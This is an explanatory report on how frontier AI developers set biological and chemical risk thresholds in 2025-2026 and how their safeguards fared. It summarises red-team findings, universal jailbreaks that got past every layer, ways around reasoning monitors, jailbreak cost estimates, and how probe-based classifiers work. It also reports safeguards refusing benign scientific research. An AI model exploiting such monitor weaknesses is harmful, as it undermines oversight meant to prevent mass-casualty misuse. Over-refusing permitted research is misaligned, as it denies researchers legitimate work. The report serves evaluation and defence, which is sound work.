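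To protect the weights, OpenAI limits who can access them, hardens its infrastructure, controls outgoing data and monitors for theft. It also has teams for threat intelligence and insider risk. It published no measurements of these controls.

### Attacks before the launch

Sixteen red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety tried to get past the refusal training and early versions of the monitors. They made 179 submissions and considered 110 of them unsafe. They thought the other 69 were safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the model seemed too cautious. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Before launch, the company either fixed each problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

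The research organization FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the system and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which bypassed some layers of safeguards but not all. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, and that this monitoring could become a single point of failure. It still considered ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

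The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found more serious weaknesses. OpenAI wrote that its work with the institute began in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, with roughly weekly meetings. The institute repeatedly attacked prototypes, and OpenAI strengthened them between attempts. Unlike ordinary attackers, the institute's testers could read the monitors' reasoning and OpenAI's internal policy.

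Over four rounds of testing, the institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven but had not yet given the institute the updated system for further testing when it published the system card. OpenAI accepted that people might discover other attacks after release. It judged the remaining risk small enough because it expected such attacks to be hard to find, and because it expected to ban attackers and fix any jailbreak that became public.

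### GPT-5

In August, OpenAI also treated GPT-5's reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as High, but gave a different reason. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI described the model as still "on the cusp" and said the designation was primarily meant to prepare the organization for more capable updates.

SecureBio's results support the description.

| SecureBio benchmark | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
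|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | No score |

GPT-5 was about as capable as o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High four months earlier. In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT agent still scored highest on ProtocolQA, and o3 still scored highest on hands-on knowledge. The designation therefore changed more because OpenAI handled uncertainty differently than because it had measured an increase in danger. The safeguards were also easier to apply to GPT-5 because they already existed, and OpenAI reused ChatGPT agent's monitors without retesting them.

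GPT-5 was the first model with a High designation that OpenAI offered through its API, which lets other companies build products on its models. OpenAI may not know who uses those products, so it introduced an identifier for individual end users that would let it block one person without cutting off everyone else. If a developer's traffic repeatedly included dangerous requests, OpenAI would recommend the identifier and might withdraw access if the developer refused to use it.

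OpenAI can also hold back an answer to a flagged user until the monitor has checked it, and may ask developers for identity or payment details. It screens answers for biological and chemical danger even for customers whose contracts forbid it to store their data.

The card also reports a larger set of attacks.

| Testers | Effort | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| 19 red-teamers with biology PhDs, through the API | About 380 hours | 46 possible jailbreaks, 3 with practically useful information |
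| FAR.AI | 80 hours | Several partial vulnerabilities, and a possible route past the monitoring that made answers much worse |
| Participants on Gray Swan's red-teaming platform | 28,367 attempts | 277 jailbreak reports, or 0.98% |
| UK AISI | No hours given | Several jailbreaks of the model's refusals, one of which got past every layer |

OpenAI said the monitor would have blocked the three useful answers from the PhD group. It also reviewed 60 of the Gray Swan examples and found that the monitor would have blocked 58, while the other two were grading errors.

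UK AISI's jailbreak was the exception, and OpenAI was still patching the vulnerability when it wrote the card. The company argued that anyone developing the attack would have triggered many flags and eventually been banned. That would deter the inventor, but a person who got the finished jailbreak from someone else would not have to repeat the failed attempts that led to the flags.

### Why gpt-oss had to be below High

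On 5 August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company cannot add safeguards or withdraw access after such a release.

OpenAI could apply the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 without settling whether either model had reached High. It could not do the same for an open-weight model, because monitors, bans and trusted access only work when people use the model through OpenAI's systems. Refusal training remains in the weights, but Wallace and colleagues found that further training could bring refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without making the model less capable.

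If OpenAI had been unable to rule out High, it would have had no lasting safeguards to justify the release. It therefore needed to firmly rule out High even for the most dangerous version an attacker could make from the weights.

The company therefore tried to make that version itself, using the larger model. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least $1 million for computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build an equivalent from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, trained it to search the web, and gave it specialist biology data. Because laboratory troubleshooting was its weakest area, they had o3 insert errors into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

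The retrained model still scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA. It also scored below OpenAI's threshold on TroubleshootingBench, a new test based on 52 protocols that experts had used themselves and that are not available online. The threshold was 36.4 per cent, the 80th percentile among 12 experts. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in biology and chemistry, and that a version trained for cyberattacks had not reached High either.

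The margin was narrow for a decision that OpenAI could not reverse. On SecureBio's automated tests, the retrained model performed about as well as o3, though SecureBio found it less reliable and less thorough overall. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High but had also described its models before ChatGPT agent as on the cusp of it. In the same month, OpenAI designated GPT-5 as High, although its scores were similar to o3's. The two decisions are consistent only because OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High without claiming that the model had crossed the threshold.

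The evidence from laboratory troubleshooting is stronger, but ChatGPT agent had also scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI had not taken that score as proof that the agent was safe. One outside reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test, saying it provided a unique signal and removing it would leave a major gap.

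Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might not have found the model's full ability. Their training data were limited, their tools were basic, and an attacker might restore biology data that OpenAI had filtered out. They found that this filtering, which cut some biology data by about half, had made little difference, since gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose data had no such cut. This suggests that an attacker would gain little by restoring the data.

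Wallace and colleagues also asked how much the release would add to what was already available. On most of the biology tests, at least one of three existing open models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) came close to gpt-oss. OpenAI had not retrained those models to be dangerous, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. But a small addition is safe only if the total remains below the High threshold, and they warned that a series of open releases, none of them a large advance, could gradually reach it. OpenAI had given the same reason for caution in July.

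Reviewers from SecureBio and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the method, as did the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. The new troubleshooting test was one result. METR (2025) said it had not assessed the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. In a later post on external testing, OpenAI said it had asked for a review of its work because repeating the fine-tuning would have taken too many resources. OpenAI's decision to rule out High capability therefore depends on its own attempt to make the model dangerous.

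### Reactions to the designations

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, welcomed the July decision. Teran praised OpenAI in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* for acting without definitive evidence and for publishing detailed information about its tests. But she thought the safeguards should ultimately be judged by how they performed in use, and she asked how well they would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for trusted access, and how quickly it would catch someone exploiting the system.

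Some press coverage treated OpenAI's precautionary designation as a finding about what the model could do. Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* that the designation meant the model could give novices meaningful assistance, although she also reported that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence. The text of Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) said only that the model might raise the risk.

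Nolan quoted Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who called the biological risk "very real" and said that an unprotected ChatGPT agent could offer advice closer to an expert's. He could not say for sure that the agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but he thought releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* objected that the public was relying on the "good graces" of AI companies to apply safeguards at all. OpenAI had also judged for itself that its protections were sufficient.

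*ChatGPT Agent*, a July 2025 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, described the model's performance as similar to that of earlier models such as o3. It criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it had implemented the security controls its framework requires for a High model. It also argued that the security standard was so weak and vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it. Anthropic had at least said which groups of attackers its ASL-3 security should stop, which gave critics something specific to dispute.

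## Google DeepMind, xAI and the developers that declared nothing, 2025

On 1 August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with additional safeguards against CBRN misuse, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the level of capability the company considered dangerous. Later that month xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, disclosed that it had put biological and chemical filters on Grok 4, which it had released in July. Meta and the main Chinese laboratories made no such announcement that year.

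The companies that acted had similar evidence. Their models did well on written biology questions, specialists found that the models gave real but uneven help with planning an attack, and hardly anyone had tested novices in a laboratory. Each company's declaration depended heavily on the wording of its policy.

### Google DeepMind's two thresholds

Google DeepMind pairs each Critical Capability Level (CCL), its name for a capability threshold, with a lower test score called the alert threshold. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, in force from February to September 2025, describes the alert as a flag that a model may reach the CCL "before the evaluations are run again".

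Where the alert should be set therefore depends on how fast models improve and how often the company tests them. In a hypothetical example, a model becomes dangerous at 80 points on some test, scores rise by up to 5 points a month, and the company tests every three months. The alert has to be set at 65, because a model with a higher score could pass 80 before the next test. With monthly tests, it could be set at 75. So one of the ways Google DeepMind responds to an alert is to test more often.

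The company also examines the model more closely to decide whether it has reached the CCL. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that if the evidence does not settle the question, the company labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and adds safeguards. That label is a precaution, whereas an alert alone means that a model may reach the CCL before the next tests.

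### The cyber alert

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks, but the public learned of this only after its release. The model was available by 2 April 2025, when a Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested it before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed on 16 April and left the dangerous-capability results for a later report. The results Google DeepMind then published covered versions of the model up to mid-June.

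The CCL, Cyber Uplift Level 1, covers help that makes a high-impact cyberattack at least ten times cheaper. Google DeepMind tested for it with challenges in which a model has to break into a simulated system and find hidden information. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, which are set at the level of an experienced professional. The company judged that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. It then deployed safeguards and tested more often, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025).

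Deep Think also reached the alert threshold in August. It solved only 4 of the 12 hard challenges, but Google DeepMind had made some of them harder by making them more realistic. Deep Think did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the revised set.

In November, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12. The score rose partly because Google DeepMind gave the new model more steps and additional tools, including web search. The model solved two of the challenges through unintended shortcuts, though the company's experts thought it could probably have solved them properly.

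The test was now close to saturation. Google DeepMind had expected this and had prepared 13 harder challenges that simulate an attack from start to finish. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and the company concluded that the model was still below the CCL. This result is good evidence that the model could not carry out such attacks alone, but weaker evidence about uplift, because a model that cannot finish an attack may still save a skilled attacker a lot of work.

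### Deep Think and the CBRN alert

In June, Google DeepMind thought that models developed before its next regular tests were unlikely to reach the CBRN level. Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, came out about six weeks later. It reached the CBRN alert, and the company could not rule out that it had also reached the CCL, so the alert gave no advance warning. The company found this through a separate rule that requires extra tests when a model appears exceptionally more capable than its predecessors.

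The CCL covered significant help with scientific protocols that would substantially increase the ability of "a low-resourced actor" to cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind based its assessment mainly on the model's general capabilities and the judgement of eight internal and seven external experts. The experts worked through attack scenarios, estimating how much the model would improve an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the chance of success without the model varied, but they thought the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. The model card does not include the estimates or the score that counts as an alert.

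The other tests were less alarming. Deep Think outscored earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice benchmark in biology and chemistry, and its written answers were often more detailed. But it did not help consistently with every bottleneck, which Google DeepMind had also found with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In interim results, outside testers reported occasional errors that only an expert would notice, which would make the model less dependable for a novice.

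Google DeepMind released the model with measures to block dangerous answers, usage limits, and monitoring after the fact. An automated system flags suspicious conversations, human reviewers including CBRN specialists examine them, and the company can disable accounts. Before launch, its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed an internal safety case, a structured argument that these measures addressed the risks.

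Outsiders could not check that argument, because the company published no results from its attempts to get past the safeguards. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* criticized Google DeepMind for not even saying that classifiers blocked bad answers. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published measurements of what their classifiers caught.

The designation also required no new protection for the model's weights. Google DeepMind's framework called for SL2, the second of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, which the company said it already met. AI Lab Watch found that claim credible but thought SL3 was appropriate, because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. Anthropic had similar concerns about biology, but its ASL-3 Standard required a different level of security, one meant to stop criminal groups.

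### A more capable model below the alert

In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that later analysis had confirmed Deep Think was below the CBRN level. It did not publish the analysis. It also reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached even the alert threshold, although it scored higher on a set of laboratory questions and about the same in virology.

Google DeepMind had rewritten the CCL between the two releases. In September, it said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest measures (Google DeepMind, 2025).

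| Part of the CBRN level | Deep Think, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Person helped | Low-resourced actor | Low to medium resourced actor |
| Help given | Significant assistance with dual-use scientific protocols | Uplift in reference scenarios |
| Consequence | Substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event | Additional expected harm at severe scale |

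The new wording includes more people but depends on expected harm, the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose an attack would kill 10,000 people, and a model raises a novice's chance of success from one in a million to three in a million. That triples the novice's chance, which might count as a substantial increase in ability, but it adds only 0.02 expected deaths per attempt. Whether that matters depends on how many people try, and Google DeepMind acknowledged that such numbers are very uncertain.

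The company also had new evidence from its red-teamers, who found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time and offered minimal uplift to the attackers covered by the CCL. Outside testers thought it might help technically trained users work faster but was of little use, and sometimes a hindrance, to people with less training. Google DeepMind also considered early results from a laboratory trial that included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the definition and the evidence changed together, outsiders cannot tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the alert under the August rules.

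By November 2025, Google DeepMind was applying CBRN safeguards to Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, although the model had not triggered them.

### xAI adds filters after release

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported a week later that Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI had not published the results. By 15 July, simple filters were blocking some chemical and biological queries, according to an update to an anonymous tester's post, *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025). xAI published a model card and a risk policy on 20 August, six weeks after the release.

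xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) attributed the filters to the model's "strong dual-use biological capabilities" and its strong knowledge of chemistry.

| Test | Grok 4 through the API | Grok 4 on the web | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 60% | 71% | 22.1% |
| BioLP-Bench, finding errors in laboratory protocols | 47% | 44% | 38.4% |

The virology comparison is rough because the experts' average comes from the full test, which includes images. xAI noted that a high score shows greater capability, not necessarily greater risk, but still treated these results as sufficient reason to add filters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 had also beaten the virologists' average, and their developers had classified both models as below their thresholds.

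xAI's policy contained no biological capability threshold that Grok 4 could cross. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), from February, had offered 15 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test as an example of a threshold and left the real figures for later. Grok 4 scored at least four times that. The final policy, xAI (2025), dropped the example and set a condition for the safeguards instead. The company may deploy a system if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal set about biology and chemistry. The filters therefore do not count as an activation in the sense of a release under safeguards tied to a capability threshold.

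A limit on answers lets the company protect the model without first settling how dangerous it is. But 1 in 20 is a loose limit if a user can try again. If each rewording of a question had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 64 per cent of the time. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that xAI did not say whether the limit applied when users tried jailbreaks, and that a low average gives little assurance against a universal jailbreak.

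The filters cover five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon: planning, evading supply controls, obtaining materials, understanding what makes pathogens dangerous, and laboratory methods. xAI chose these steps with SecureBio, RAND and other specialists. About a week after the company published the policy, AI Lab Watch found that Grok 4 still answered a direct request for instructions on making the nerve agent sarin, but a few days later it no longer did. In another post, the blog acknowledged that xAI might have kept its filters narrow on purpose. That is hard to reconcile with the policy, which restricts help with producing the most tightly controlled chemical weapons, a group that includes sarin.

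The first version of the model card also described tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in a paragraph that xAI removed within two days without announcing the change or giving a reason. According to AI Lab Watch's quotation of the paragraph, Grok 4 without safeguards "poses a plausible risk of assisting a non-expert" in making a chemical or biological weapon. If the quotation is accurate, the institute found Grok 4 similar in this respect to other leading models, whatever their developers had declared.

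xAI documented its later models sooner. Its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published in September, describes safety tests done before release. The filters for biological and chemical weapons were still in place in November, according to the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025).

### Developers without an activation

At the Seoul summit in May 2024 or afterwards, twenty companies promised to publish safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. The twelve included Meta but no Chinese laboratory.

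Epoch AI's June comparison had found almost no information about biological testing from Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, and the Future of Life Institute found no human trial at Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer.

A company may have run tests without publishing the results. Epoch AI had found no published results from xAI in June, and xAI published scores in August. But without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether a model is safely below a threshold or whether its developer has checked. Anthropic had promised to add safeguards when it could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold. A company that has made no such promise can release a model without settling the question.

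Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba also released models for anyone to download. As with gpt-oss, classifiers and account bans could not protect such models. A developer that could not rule out a dangerous capability would have to withhold the weights, remove the capability so that further training could not restore it, or accept the risk.

### What safeguards achieve when similar models are open

A safeguard prevents harm only if an attacker cannot get equally good help elsewhere. AI Lab Watch argued that a developer only needs to stop its model from giving attackers more help than they could get from open, poorly protected or stolen models. On that view, protecting a model does less good as those models catch up with it.

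In biology, the gap in 2025 appears to have been small. About four months after o3 came out, a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had retrained roughly matched it on SecureBio's tests, as did GPT-5. Someone who retrained gpt-oss could therefore have had a model without safeguards that did about as well on these tests as one OpenAI was protecting.

The comparison overstates how easily an attacker could replace GPT-5, because the retrained model was less reliable and few novices could do the retraining themselves. But a single capable group could publish a retrained version for everyone else to use.

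If open models are four months behind, safeguards on a new leading model still delay easy access to its abilities by about four months, which governments and suppliers could use to tighten controls on dangerous materials. The most capable models would also remain protected for as long as open models stayed behind. But a capability threshold is a fixed level, so once open models pass it, novices can get dangerous help without safeguards, even if the protected models are by then much more capable.

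Google DeepMind acknowledged this dependence on other companies in its *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1* of April 2026, which says its measures would reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". The policies that Anthropic and OpenAI had in force in 2025 also allowed for rivals that did not cooperate. AI Lab Watch quoted a clause under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own models would then add little risk. In that case Anthropic would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI had a similar clause but promised to remain more protective than the rival, while xAI had no such clause.

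The reasoning behind such clauses may be sound for a single company, but if several companies relied on them, the least careful developer could lead all the others to weaken their safeguards. OpenAI's condition limits this by requiring the company to keep its safeguards above the rival's level, but that level could be very low.

| Developer | Wording of the trigger | Evidence in 2025 | Public declaration | Safeguards added |
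|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help with CBRN weapons for people with basic STEM backgrounds | Planning trial close to its limit; specialists concerned; critical failures in every plan | Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3; threshold not ruled out | Real-time classifiers, monitoring, bug bounty, over 100 security controls |
| OpenAI | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" for novices with known biological or chemical threats | Specialists concerned; mixed test results | ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 treated as High, without proof of a crossing | Two-stage monitoring, human review, account bans |
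| Google DeepMind | Significant help for a low-resourced actor; lower alert threshold | Experts saw substantial uplift in some steps | Deep Think at the alert, CCL not ruled out; later judged below the CCL | Blocking of dangerous answers, monitoring, account bans; security already at SL2 |
| xAI | No biological capability threshold; fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions answered | Grok 4 above expert scores on two biology tests | Strong biological and chemical capabilities, low overall risk | Topic filters, first noted six days after release |
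| Meta | Published a safety policy; announced no trigger reached | Brief statement that it had tested Llama 4 | None | None announced |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI | Not among the companies with policies listed by METR | Epoch AI found no results from DeepSeek or Alibaba by June | None | None announced |

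## How the safeguards held up after release, mid-2025 to 2026

Outsiders began testing the new safeguards as soon as the models were public. On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Ian McKenzie of the research organization FAR.AI got the model to write detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon, as FAR.AI reported in its newsletter *2025 Q2* (2025). According to the blog post *Claude 4 You*, the effort took six hours.

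McKenzie's request was outside the scope of the new classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons. For chemical weapons, Opus 4 still relied on older protections such as refusal training. The attack is therefore poor evidence about the classifiers, but it shows that leaving chemical weapons for later exposed the model to such attacks from the first day.

FAR.AI then extended the method to other domains and began talks with Anthropic about a fix. In its next newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), it called the weaknesses critical and wrote that it had worked with Anthropic to reduce the risk. It didn't describe the fix, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the method still worked. Later classifiers that Anthropic tested with Opus 4 did cover all four kinds of CBRN weapon.

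FAR.AI's account of GPT-5 is more worrying than OpenAI's system card. OpenAI listed several partial vulnerabilities and a possible route past the monitoring. FAR.AI wrote that it had fully bypassed all the real-time safeguards, and that OpenAI dealt with the weakness before release. Both may be describing the same route, which OpenAI said made the model's answers much worse. FAR.AI still found GPT-5 better protected against CBRN misuse than earlier OpenAI models such as o3.

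### The time an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) measures safeguards by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. It compares two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. The expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known weakness to jailbreak the older model, but needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new method for the newer one.

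The institute did not name the models, so the roughly 40-fold improvement cannot be credited to any one company. It attributed the progress to the extra layers of safeguards that several developers had added, including Anthropic's classifiers, and to more work on finding and fixing jailbreaks. Seven hours is still less than a working day, and although the institute expected a novice to need far longer, a novice could also use a method that an expert had published or sold.

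The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It also reported that the jailbroken systems answered nearly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. This weakens one part of Anthropic's case for the ASL-3 safeguards, that jailbreaks tend to make answers worse.

Some jailbreaks make a model less accurate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a follow-up to the paper on the original classifiers, reports that Opus 4 scored 74.2 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions without a jailbreak, 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent under another. The difference between the attacks suggests that a persistent attacker could find a method that reduces accuracy even less.

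Protection was much weaker outside biology. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the institute's work, reported that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute also found that a model's general ability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well it resisted attacks, so the differences depend mostly on how much work a developer puts into its defences.

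In April 2026, the institute developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. As with ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, there is therefore more public information about the attacks than about whether the fixes worked.

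AIM Intelligence, a South Korean company that sells AI security, claimed a much shorter time in February 2026, saying it had bypassed Claude Opus 4.6 within 30 minutes. Its press release, which CIO Influence published as *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes*, describes instructions for making sarin and the smallpox virus. Smallpox would be well within the classifiers' scope, so the claim would be serious if true, but it is unverified and deserves less weight. Instructions that look detailed to a security tester can also contain errors that a virologist would notice.

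### Four developers compared

Most tests cover one company's model, and test conditions vary. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI tested four models with the same attacks. It broke known jailbreaks into their basic components, wrote software to recombine them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons. It then estimated how much an attacker with the same software would have to spend to find a universal attack.

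| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for an attack that worked in every domain, $24 for cyberattacks alone |

The two companies whose models withstood the attacks had also published the most evidence about their safeguards in 2025. Google DeepMind had asked the public to trust an internal safety case for Deep Think. Breaking the safeguards on a later Gemini model cost less than $300, which is a reason to doubt that such trust is enough. FAR.AI found that every weakness involved a known class of attack for which other developers already used a defence.

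The prices measure how hard a jailbreak is to find with FAR.AI's software, not what one would sell for. They also apply only to an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert tester found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI deliberately left out some attacks. It had also already helped Anthropic and OpenAI find weaknesses, which may have prepared both companies unusually well for its methods.

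SecureBio's pre-release assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol was less favourable about the safeguards, according to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026). This is consistent with FAR.AI's result, because a model may answer some dangerous requests without any jailbreak even if no method can get it to answer three quarters of them.

FAR.AI also argued that if one model refuses an attacker, the attacker will probably try another. Poorly protected closed models therefore limit what Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards can achieve, just as open-weight models do.

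### Constitutional Classifiers++

The original classifiers judged the user's message and the model's answer separately. Further red-teaming showed that attackers could exploit this, because an answer that looks harmless alone may be plainly dangerous when read with the question. Sharma and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together while the model is still writing. It resisted attacks better but needed 50 per cent more computation than the original classifiers.

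A two-stage design reduced the compute needed. The first classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. Because it only passes exchanges on, it can raise many false alarms without blocking anyone. In the initial two-stage version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the stronger one and passed on about 10 per cent of the traffic. Together, the two stages used about 43 per cent of the compute needed to run the stronger classifier on every exchange. Newer models and better software reduced this further.

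In the final version, a linear probe replaces the low-compute classifier. While Claude processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

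The probe has to score an exchange before it is complete, but its training examples carry only one label for the whole exchange. If a harmful and a harmless exchange begin with the same words, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 per cent estimate of harm for that opening, although nothing in it is dangerous yet. The researchers solved this by giving more weight in training to the places where the probe's score for harm is highest. A harmless opening then has little influence, but a confident false alarm is penalised heavily. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not stop an answer.

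The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the system then combines their scores. The combined score works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Computing cost, earliest system = 100 | Ordinary traffic refused | Red-team attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
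| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Two-stage system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

A jailbreak is high-risk if it draws out answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the earliest system drew answers to all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours each. Only one jailbreak drew answers to all eight against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

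No participant in Anthropic's bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. An unclaimed bounty is therefore weaker evidence of security than it appears, since the most capable attackers may not have taken part.

Red-teamers attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find and did not get answers to all eight questions. One jailbreak is too few to show how much the probe improved robustness. At the earliest system's rate, red-teamers would have found three or four on average in 198,000 attempts, but about 12 per cent of the time they would have found one or none by chance. At the rate of the two-stage system without a probe, they would have found one or none about half the time. Anthropic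 also changed the questions and rewards between rounds, which makes the rates harder to compare.

The saving in computation is much clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add about 1 per cent to the computation needed to run Opus 4, compared with 23.7 per cent for the prototype of early 2025. Running costs are therefore no longer a strong reason for a developer to go without such classifiers, although it would still have to build them and pay people to attack them.

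### Blocked research and vetted access

Anthropic reported that the new system refused 87 per cent less traffic than the original, comparing 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent measured for the 2025 prototype. Compared with the earliest system in the table, the reduction is only about a third, and both versions without the probe refused less than the new system. The 0.05 per cent figure comes from a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that began in December 2025. Sharma and colleagues call the trial a shadow deployment, which usually means that a system judges real traffic without acting on it.

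Most users would never notice a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, or one query in 2,000, but this average is a poor measure of the effect on researchers because refusals are not spread evenly. Sharma and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. In an invented example, if biologists sent one query in 200 and received all the refusals, the classifiers would block a tenth of their queries while the overall rate stayed at 0.05 per cent.

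The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) collected some of those researchers' experience in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), which draws on interviews up to the start of April. The interviews suggested that safeguards "often restrict benevolent use" of AI agents that write and run biological software. Some experts also saw a pause in efforts to connect language models to outside biology tools, which NTI thought might be due to more cautious policies at Anthropic and OpenAI. NTI did not say how many people it interviewed or how often the safeguards had blocked them, so the scan supports the view that the problem is real but cannot show how large it is.

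Developers can reduce this problem through vetted access, such as Anthropic's exemptions and OpenAI's trusted access programme. By April 2026, OpenAI was using its programme to offer GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for biology and drug discovery.

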